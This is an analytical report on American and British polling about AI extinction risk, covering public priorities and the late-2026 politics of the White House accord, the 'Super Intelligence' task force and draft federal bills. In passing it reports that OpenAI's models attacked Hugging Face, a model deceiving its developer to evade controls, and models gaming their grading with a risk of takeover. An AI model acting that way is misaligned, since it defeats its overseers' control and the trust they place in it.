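Pollsters can reliably measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys capture opinion at only one point in time. Pollsters have repeated a few questions, however. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 whether they worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) gives a baseline for one of the questions Quinnipiac repeated in September 2026. Fox News has asked voters more generally how worried they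 are about AI.

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth: worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% (2015) | 55% (2023) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
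| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% | 63% (two years later) |

Concern has mostly grown, but unevenly. More than half of Monmouth's respondents were already worried about AI threatening humanity's existence within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before the pause letter and the extinction statement. The fear then seems to have receded for a while, so the first wave of warnings evidently did not produce a lasting rise. In late 2024, 36 percent of 1,110 American adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* That was a smaller share than YouGov had found among either liberals or conservatives in 2023.

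Prompting also inflates all these numbers, because people who have never thought about AI causing extinction can still say it sounds worrying. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on the subject, avoided this by asking Americans to name the events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without suggesting any. Only about 7 percent mentioned AI in late 2022, rising to about 12 percent the following spring.

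Worry has risen most steeply among liberals. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. By 2026 they were 17 points less likely, although their own level of worry had hardly changed. Pew's question about general concern shows an earlier stage of the same shift. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. By 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

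*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults has continued to rise, along with fear of job losses. In the Fox News polls, worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30, nearly twice the average increase, although they were three times as likely as voters over 65 to use AI every month. Using AI does not seem to reassure people. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 percent of those who often used AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never did.

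### Slow it down, but don't stop it

Most Americans want more caution on AI than their government has shown. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent wanted it faster. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters in another poll that September said AI was moving too fast.

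Support for a pause depends a good deal on the alternatives offered. In Public First's poll for Politico, respondents preferred pausing the development of more advanced systems because existing ones are capable enough to continuing because of the benefits, by 48 to 31 percent. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Evidently, many people who choose a pause over continuing would choose a slowdown if it were offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

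This puts the typical American closer to Amodei's pacing proposal than to the 2025 call for prohibition. People are more hostile to superintelligence specifically. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligence.

Regulation is even more popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By October most voters wanted new rules and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*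 (2026).

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different ways to find out how far support depends on wording. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models.

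A 19-point range is fairly narrow, which suggests that the majority for oversight is real. But the institute wrote all eight versions. When opponents of California's SB 1047 wrote the question about the bill in 2024, support dropped by more than 30 points. The eight questions don't show how voters would answer after hearing that a rule might put some of them out of work or let China take the lead.

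The race with China is a lower priority for the public than for the officials who invoke it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that voters in those two states also preferred safety measures to winning the AI race.

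Britons seem to want much the same. In a survey of about 3,500 people in Britain, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product. Britain still has no law that gives regulators that power over frontier models. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes worry growing there too in the week of the September 2026 warnings.

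### Whom people trust

The public has little trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3 percent had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent had some, and 45 percent had none. Johnson (2026) also writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's interest.

Political parties do little better. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026 found that they trusted neither party to deal with AI (The Washington Times, 2026). A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage on the issue (Rothschild, 2026), but a few weeks later an AP-NORC poll found that neither party had one.

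In three polls, 52, 56 and 67 percent of respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The lowest figure comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, in which 19 percent approved and 29 percent chose "not sure". The middle figure comes from a November poll of registered voters, in which 26 percent approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC found the highest figure, among all adults. The results may differ more because of how easily people could say they didn't know than because of any change in his standing.

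AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public on some questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Among the public, 64 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts. Most of these experts were not the safety researchers who publish the highest estimates of extinction risk, and even researchers who take that risk seriously often expect AI to do a great deal of good otherwise.

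The public and the experts do agree about regulation. In both groups, well over half feared that the government would not go far enough, and more than half had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. This agreement makes it harder for politicians to dismiss public support for regulation as ignorance.

### Nine in ten of the worried put other issues first

The Argument asked the same voters about both AI extinction and their top political issues. Jain reports that 27 percent thought extinction likely, and that 25 percent of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. This means that about 93 percent (25 divided by 27) of those who thought extinction likely cared more about at least two other political issues.

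About 2 percent of voters both thought AI was likely to cause extinction and ranked it among their top two priorities. But 6 percent of all voters ranked AI that highly, so about two-thirds of those who prioritised it did not think it was likely to cause extinction. Voters who thought extinction likely were barely more inclined to prioritise AI than other voters.

| Voters | Share of all voters | Of whom AI is a top-two issue | Rate |
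|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 27% | about 2% of all voters | about 7% |
| Don't say it is likely | 73% | about 4% of all voters | about 5% |

The difference between 7 and 5 percent is small and may not be real, because the figures are rounded and 2 percent of this sample is only about 60 people. If fear of extinction were leading people to make AI a priority, the first rate should be several times the second.

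The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, since someone who worries most about prices and health care may still rank AI third. The question about extinction, as he describes it, also gave no date, and a person who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years can reasonably vote based on the cost of rent.

AI's rank also depends on which issues it is compared with. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports research by the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with The Argument's 6 percent, since a person's top two has room for only two issues and the economy is usually one of them. Gizmodo's article treats AI as an economic danger, which fits the finding that most people who prioritise AI are thinking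 of something other than extinction.

### Agreement is cheap until the question names a price

People can tell a pollster that AI should be safe without giving anything up. If this explains why worry about AI has rarely become a priority, support for safety should shrink as the sacrifice becomes more specific, and to some extent it does. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But when Public First asked about making systems safer if it meant falling behind other countries, only 43 percent found this acceptable, and 37 percent would rather take the risk to keep America's lead.

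Different people answered these polls, so the decline from 86 to 43 percent is only suggestive. But it matches how people weigh human control of AI against competition with China. When they rate the two separately, they call both important, though competition less often, and they divide when they have to choose. More still choose safety, which is more favorable to regulation than the cheap-talk explanation predicts.

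People also haven't worked out the details of what they support. "Slowing AI down" is at least as vague as a universal basic income, one of the far-reaching measures that voters polled by The Argument backed if AI caused the problems they feared. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that a universal basic income could mean giving everyone $15,000 or $50,000.

### A danger nobody has felt yet

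Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives. As evidence, Jain cites the survey's finding that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He compares the risk of extinction with abortion as a political issue. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the court did so in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make people care about AI in the same way.

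The abortion case shows that a settled opinion can suddenly become politically important. It is a less reassuring precedent for extinction, because voters could respond to the court's decision at the next election, but nobody would be left to respond to an extinction.

If remoteness were the main obstacle, the July break-in and the September warnings should have moved opinion, but there is little evidence on whether they did. In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 53 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, so most of the rise since April 2025 had come before either event. This is a weak test, though, because an attack on a software company and a warning about the end of the decade may not change what people expect from AI in daily life.

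The Cold War shows that people can organise against a danger to the whole species. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that November voters approved the idea in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. But these campaigners had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and they could state their demand in one word, "freeze".

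Protests against AI have been tiny by comparison. About 60people joined one organised by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. A few hundred marched in London in February 2026, and not all of them came because they were worried about extinction. Even a campaign with millions of sympathisers may draw crowds this small if most of them have other priorities.

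### Nearer worries

People who worry about AI have many reasons besides human extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

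Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job. He could imagine self-driving trucks "just running up and down I-35" all day and night. With a worry like this, people can say where the harm would happen and who would probably suffer it, and a politician can promise to do something about it. The same is true of worries about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on the day of the November midterms, 42 percent of registered voters said that limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue to them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*).

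Nearer worries seem to explain more of the gap than anything else in these polls. This fits The Argument's finding that most voters who prioritise AI don't think extinction is likely, and it explains how AI can become a serious election issue without extinction becoming one. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that nearer worries compete with concern about extinction, and a voter who wants tighter control of AI companies because of jobs may support some of the same laws as a voter who fears extinction. But laws that protect truck drivers or limit data centres need not include any test for models that might escape control.

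### Nobody to vote for

Voters who worry about AI have no reason to base their vote on it if they see no difference between the candidates on the issue. For most of 2026, voters either trusted neither party on AI or trusted one slightly more than the other. In Pew's 2024 survey, about six in ten Americans also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. This helplessness is hard to distinguish from indifference in a poll, because both lead people to rank another issue first. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was frustrated rather than indifferent when she complained to the Associated Press that Trump would let companies "do whatever they want".

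Distrust of the people giving the warnings is a weaker explanation, at least for whether the public believes them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47 percent were worried about the danger and also distrusted the executives who describe it. Their distrust may even add to their fear, since these executives are in charge. It could still make them suspicious of a remedy proposed by a chief executive, and it helps explain why rules that call for independent standards are so popular.

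Voters also got few cues from party leaders until September 2026, because most of them said little about extinction. Democrats and Republicans hardly argued over it, so a voter following the news had no party position to adopt. In September the leaders of the two parties took opposite sides, which is the best reason to expect the issue to become more important to voters.

The public could become more partisan about the danger. Republicans were already divided before Trump called it a hoax. *Poll* (2026), a May article on the party's splits over AI, reports that Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement were split 42 to 42 percent between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China.

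The day after Trump's "hoax" posts, the *Trump and AI* survey began asking likely voters whether they gave priority to safety or innovation in AI. Respondents chose safety by 76 to 12 percent overall and by 73 to 18 among Republicans. Most Republicans were therefore willing to put safety first while the president was ridiculing the people who asked for it. They had not necessarily become more cautious since May, because this question did not mention China. Of the same Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. On AI, 42 percent were unsure, which leaves him considerable room to persuade them.

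By the following week only 29 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. Trump's signal may have made the danger seem smaller to them without making safety unpopular. But the gap may already have existed, since liberals had been moving away from conservatives on this question for some time, perhaps in reaction to Trump's alliance with technology companies.

### What September 2026 changed

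The September warnings drew pollsters' attention, and within a month Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC had all asked about AI. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Democrats responded quickly. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, quoted by Common Dreams alongside the Politico poll, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

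It is harder to tell whether ordinary voters came to rank AI higher among their priorities. Approval of Trump's handling of AI was still low in November. That December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported its own poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Both findings concern what people want from a president, but a voter can want a slowdown and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The best test would be to ask voters The Argument's two questions again and see whether the share who both expected extinction and prioritised AI had grown from roughly 2 percent. The finding that 42 percent called limits on data centres very important is a poor substitute, because a person can hold that view solely out of concern about electricity bills.

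## October to December 2026: a voluntary accord, an election and draft laws

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, executives of six companies signed a safety accord with him at the White House. The same day, he signed an order renaming AI, and an objection in the Senate stopped a bill on safety reviews. Five weeks later, voters gave control of both houses of Congress to the Democrats, some of whom were drafting much stricter rules.

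### The accord, the new name and the objection

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which each of six companies would set internal controls for its own models, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review whether it was keeping to the accord. No company faces a penalty for breaking it. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the voluntary commitments of 2023, were not among them.

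The accord commits Anthropic and OpenAI to less than they had already promised that month. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could publish their findings, whereas an auditor normally reports to the client who pays. But the accord also covers Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had made no similar promises.

On 16 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's leaders with Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others (ARI, 2026). The groups called voluntary transparency "a step forward" but argued that it goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Thirteen days later they got independent audits, though these were voluntary.

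Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the new name applies across federal agencies. Researchers reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, but the executive branch now also uses it for ordinary AI programs.

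Trump may simply have liked the sound of "Super Intelligence". The order cannot change what a law covers, because Congress writes its own definitions. But it makes public debate harder to follow, because an official who says that Super Intelligence is safe may mean today's chatbots, and a voter who hears that somebody wants to ban superintelligence may now think of software used at the tax office.

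Senators can pass a bill quickly only if nobody objects, so the day's events in the Senate don't show how a vote would have gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill since the middle of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already judged the chance to legislate before the midterm elections "essentially shut".

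Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers of Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a provision many Democrats would not accept. Eleven days later, Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, still found little agreement on what to do.

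### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Sunday 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to put the accord into practice. A president cannot give a task force legal powers that Congress has not granted, so the Force relies on the powers its members already hold through their own offices.

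Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, during Trump's first term. The three vice chairs are:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk
- Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that campaigned against California's SB 1047
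- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025.

Anthropic is answering for its safety to a group that includes the man who tried to drive it out of military work. None of the four made a career in AI safety. But Clayton's background may matter more than it seems, because he may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have had such an organisation for decades. They must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC has to approve its rules. Hassabis had proposed something similar for AI that summer, with federal oversight. Unless a law made developers join, an AI body could expel a company but not stop it from training models.

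On Thursday 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
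| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | "Aim" to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

These steps are modest, but outsiders can check some of them. For example, a journalist can ask six companies on 1 January who their auditor is. The White House statement also addresses loss of control more directly than one might expect from this president. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement's aim that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access is a fair description of what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July.

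Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. The companies write those standards themselves, so an auditor can certify that a company follows its own rules, however weak they are. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and that none of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. The auditors of Enron, an energy company, approved books that hid enormous debts until the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects financial auditors and can punish them. Those auditors also have accounting rules that their clients didn't write. AI auditors don't yet have an oversight board or rules written by someone other than their clients, and the accord doesn't make anyone responsible for creating them.

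### Approval without a licence

No American company formally needs federal permission to release a model, but companies have good reason to get officials' agreement first. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed what could happen to a model that officials considered unsafe.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to require approval before any advanced model comes out would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the United States now has something like the licensing system that Altman proposed in 2023, but without a law, published criteria or a way to appeal.

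An informal system lets officials act within hours, as they did in June, and examine a new danger before anyone has defined it. But developers cannot know in advance what would fail, competitors cannot tell whether officials treat them equally, and the next president could abandon the practice without telling anyone. The system also lets officials put pressure on companies they dislike, a real concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

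The name "Super Intelligence" is plainly a label rather than a way of managing the risk, and the accord is mostly self-regulation, as Speaker Johnson had suggested in September. Informal approval goes further, because it seems to affect what companies release. The autumn brought outside checks that the companies control and a power to block that no statute sets out, but no binding rule and no agreement with another country.

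The partisan charge fits Trump's own conduct in an unusual way. Politicians who exploit fear usually exaggerate the danger, but Trump told voters that it was invented, then signed an accord on supervising dangerous models and put his intelligence chief in charge of it. His posts were probably at least partly for his supporters, and his officials probably take some of the risk more seriously than he admits, though they may have only hacking and foreign spies in mind. The White House's reassurances are a poor guide to how seriously officials take the risk. Its December statement said that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", in a week when the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

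### Subpoenas from the consumer agency

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas, which are backed by penalties, to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

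The FTC relies on its old authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which could give the voluntary accord some legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor monitors its models, the agency can treat the statement as deception. But a company that announces weak standards and keeps to them has deceived nobody, and one that openly withdraws from the accord probably hasn't either.

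The inquiry began in the summer, before the president called the danger a hoax, and both companies had reported incidents worth investigating. This suggests that it was not revenge for the September warnings. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI are the two developers that have publicly reported the most embarrassing failures. If disclosure leads to subpoenas, other companies may decide it is safer to say less, which would work against the purpose of the accord and the state laws.

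### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors had been preparing for the November elections since 2025. They mostly used super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wanted a single national policy on AI and opposed what it saw as a patchwork of state rules. Meta set up separate groups for state elections and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through them.

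On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The founders hoped to raise $50 million, half of what their opponents had started with. In February 2026 Anthropic, which the proposed rules would bind, gave $20 million to the group's political arm.

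Each donation fits a different theory of exploitation. Leading the Future's donors were trying to prevent rules that would cost them money. Anthropic was supporting rules that would cost it money too, though perhaps less than they would cost a competitor with weaker safety practices. Sacks would call that regulatory capture, but a company that believed its own warnings would do the same, and the size of the donation doesn't show which explanation is right.

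Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. In its advertisements, the group attacked him over his former job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, but said little about AI safety. The group would presumably have mentioned regulation if it had thought voters agreed with it on the subject. Because the race was fought on these terms, its result is little evidence of what voters think about AI, let alone about the risk of human extinction.

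According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), the Democrats' "historic" wins give them control of both the House and the Senate from 3 January 2027, and with it the power to issue subpoenas. AI probably had little to do with the result, since so few voters ranked it among their top issues, but the result could still affect AI policy. Congressional Republicans had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, while Democrats planned a large number of bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

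Within weeks, as Senate Democrats debated how to move quickly on AI, one senator proposed a select committee, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The committee could bring together work that is now scattered, but it would also take that work from chairs who may not want to give it up. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already published a framework of six principles covering both catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

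The first large investigation is about Nvidia's chips rather than AI's threat to humanity. In early December members of both parties asked Jensen Huang whether the chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known of any diversion. Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned inquiries also includes data centres, surveillance, and ties between the White House and the industry. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) shows that Democrats want to go beyond Nvidia, but the scandal involves a famous executive and will compete for time in hearings.

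Trump is the larger obstacle. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from Trump's administration. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone is present. The Democrats therefore need some Republican votes to regulate AI even if Trump agrees, and many more if he vetoes the bill.

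### Four drafts for the next Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published the most radical proposal on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the Cabinet, to police the industry. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described progressives as "drawing a line in the sand" on one type of AI.

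Three less sweeping bills were introduced or revised after the election. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below relies mostly on Hashim and colleagues at Transformer, an AI policy publication. The prospects column is a judgement.

| Bill | Sponsors | Regulator, and who tests | Power to block | Limits on pace | Prospects |
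|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | New Cabinet department | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Pause until safeguards exist | Very poor under this president |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Commerce; licensed private verifiers | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | None directly | Fair if its first Republican sponsor returns |
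| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Commerce; independent verifiers | No release without approval | None directly | Poor without a Republican |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Commerce; government evaluators inside companies | Yes, with emergency orders to halt | Regulator may cap growth in capabilities | Uncertain, but has support from both parties |

FRONTIER has the longest history. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan in July, the same week OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the attack as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

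The July version of the bill would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The under secretary would have had 180 days to produce the main regulations. The bill's list of critical incidents included loss of control and a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. Such definitions matter because California's law did not cover the July attack. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank FPF, pointed out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out models that use deception to evade controls.

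Trahan released a summary of her updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. His absence may well be connected to the change on state laws, since a single national rule was a large part of the bill's appeal to Republicans.

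Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced MONITOR on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. In a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had written that he had been "hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years" and was not sure that everyone in Congress had. He also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere. His bill amounts to a licensing system, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it.

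SAFE AI is the most detailed attempt to address the danger described in the September warnings. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. The earlier test would cover an accident like July's, which happened before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would let the government ban fully automated AI research.

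The sponsors presented the bill as the opposite of the White House's approach. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that safety under the bill would never depend "on a company's promise". The bill provides civil penalties and, as Celeste Maloy emphasised, lets Utah and other states add their own safeguards.

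The bill's weak point is how late most of it would take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start on 1 September 2028. Amodei had warned in September 2026 of a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, and bad rules written quickly could last for years. But if AI is moving as fast as the companies say, most of the law might take effect too late.

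The commerce secretary would hold the emergency power. In June, the secretary then in office took Anthropic's models offline without publishing the evidence. A statute could improve on that by setting out grounds for such action and a right to appeal, and the sponsors promise "due process". Anyone who fears that a president will use safety powers against his critics has reason to care whether the final text guarantees it.

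### Anthropic's own bill

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft was awkward for Anthropic, the company with the best record of asking for rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER. He argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that a weak law could prevent a stronger one later.

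In June Anthropic had asked for the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, and in September its chief executive had asked for companies to be held to a slower pace. A draft that makes blocking harder doesn't match either request. This is the sort of evidence that supports the commercial charge, because it shows a company being bolder in public than in its lobbying.

A kinder explanation is that Anthropic wrote the strongest bill it thought could pass while Republicans still controlled Congress, or at least one that would replace the arbitrary power it had suffered from in June with something more predictable. A company that wanted no regulation would have had little need to write a bill. But Obernolte, a Republican, had already backed a stronger proposal, so Republican opposition can't fully explain the bill's weakness. This suggests that Amodei's public position is a better guide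 to his fears than to the rules his company's lobbyists will accept.

### Limits that companies might set themselves

In November, after the election, Paul Christiano told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In September he had spoken of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

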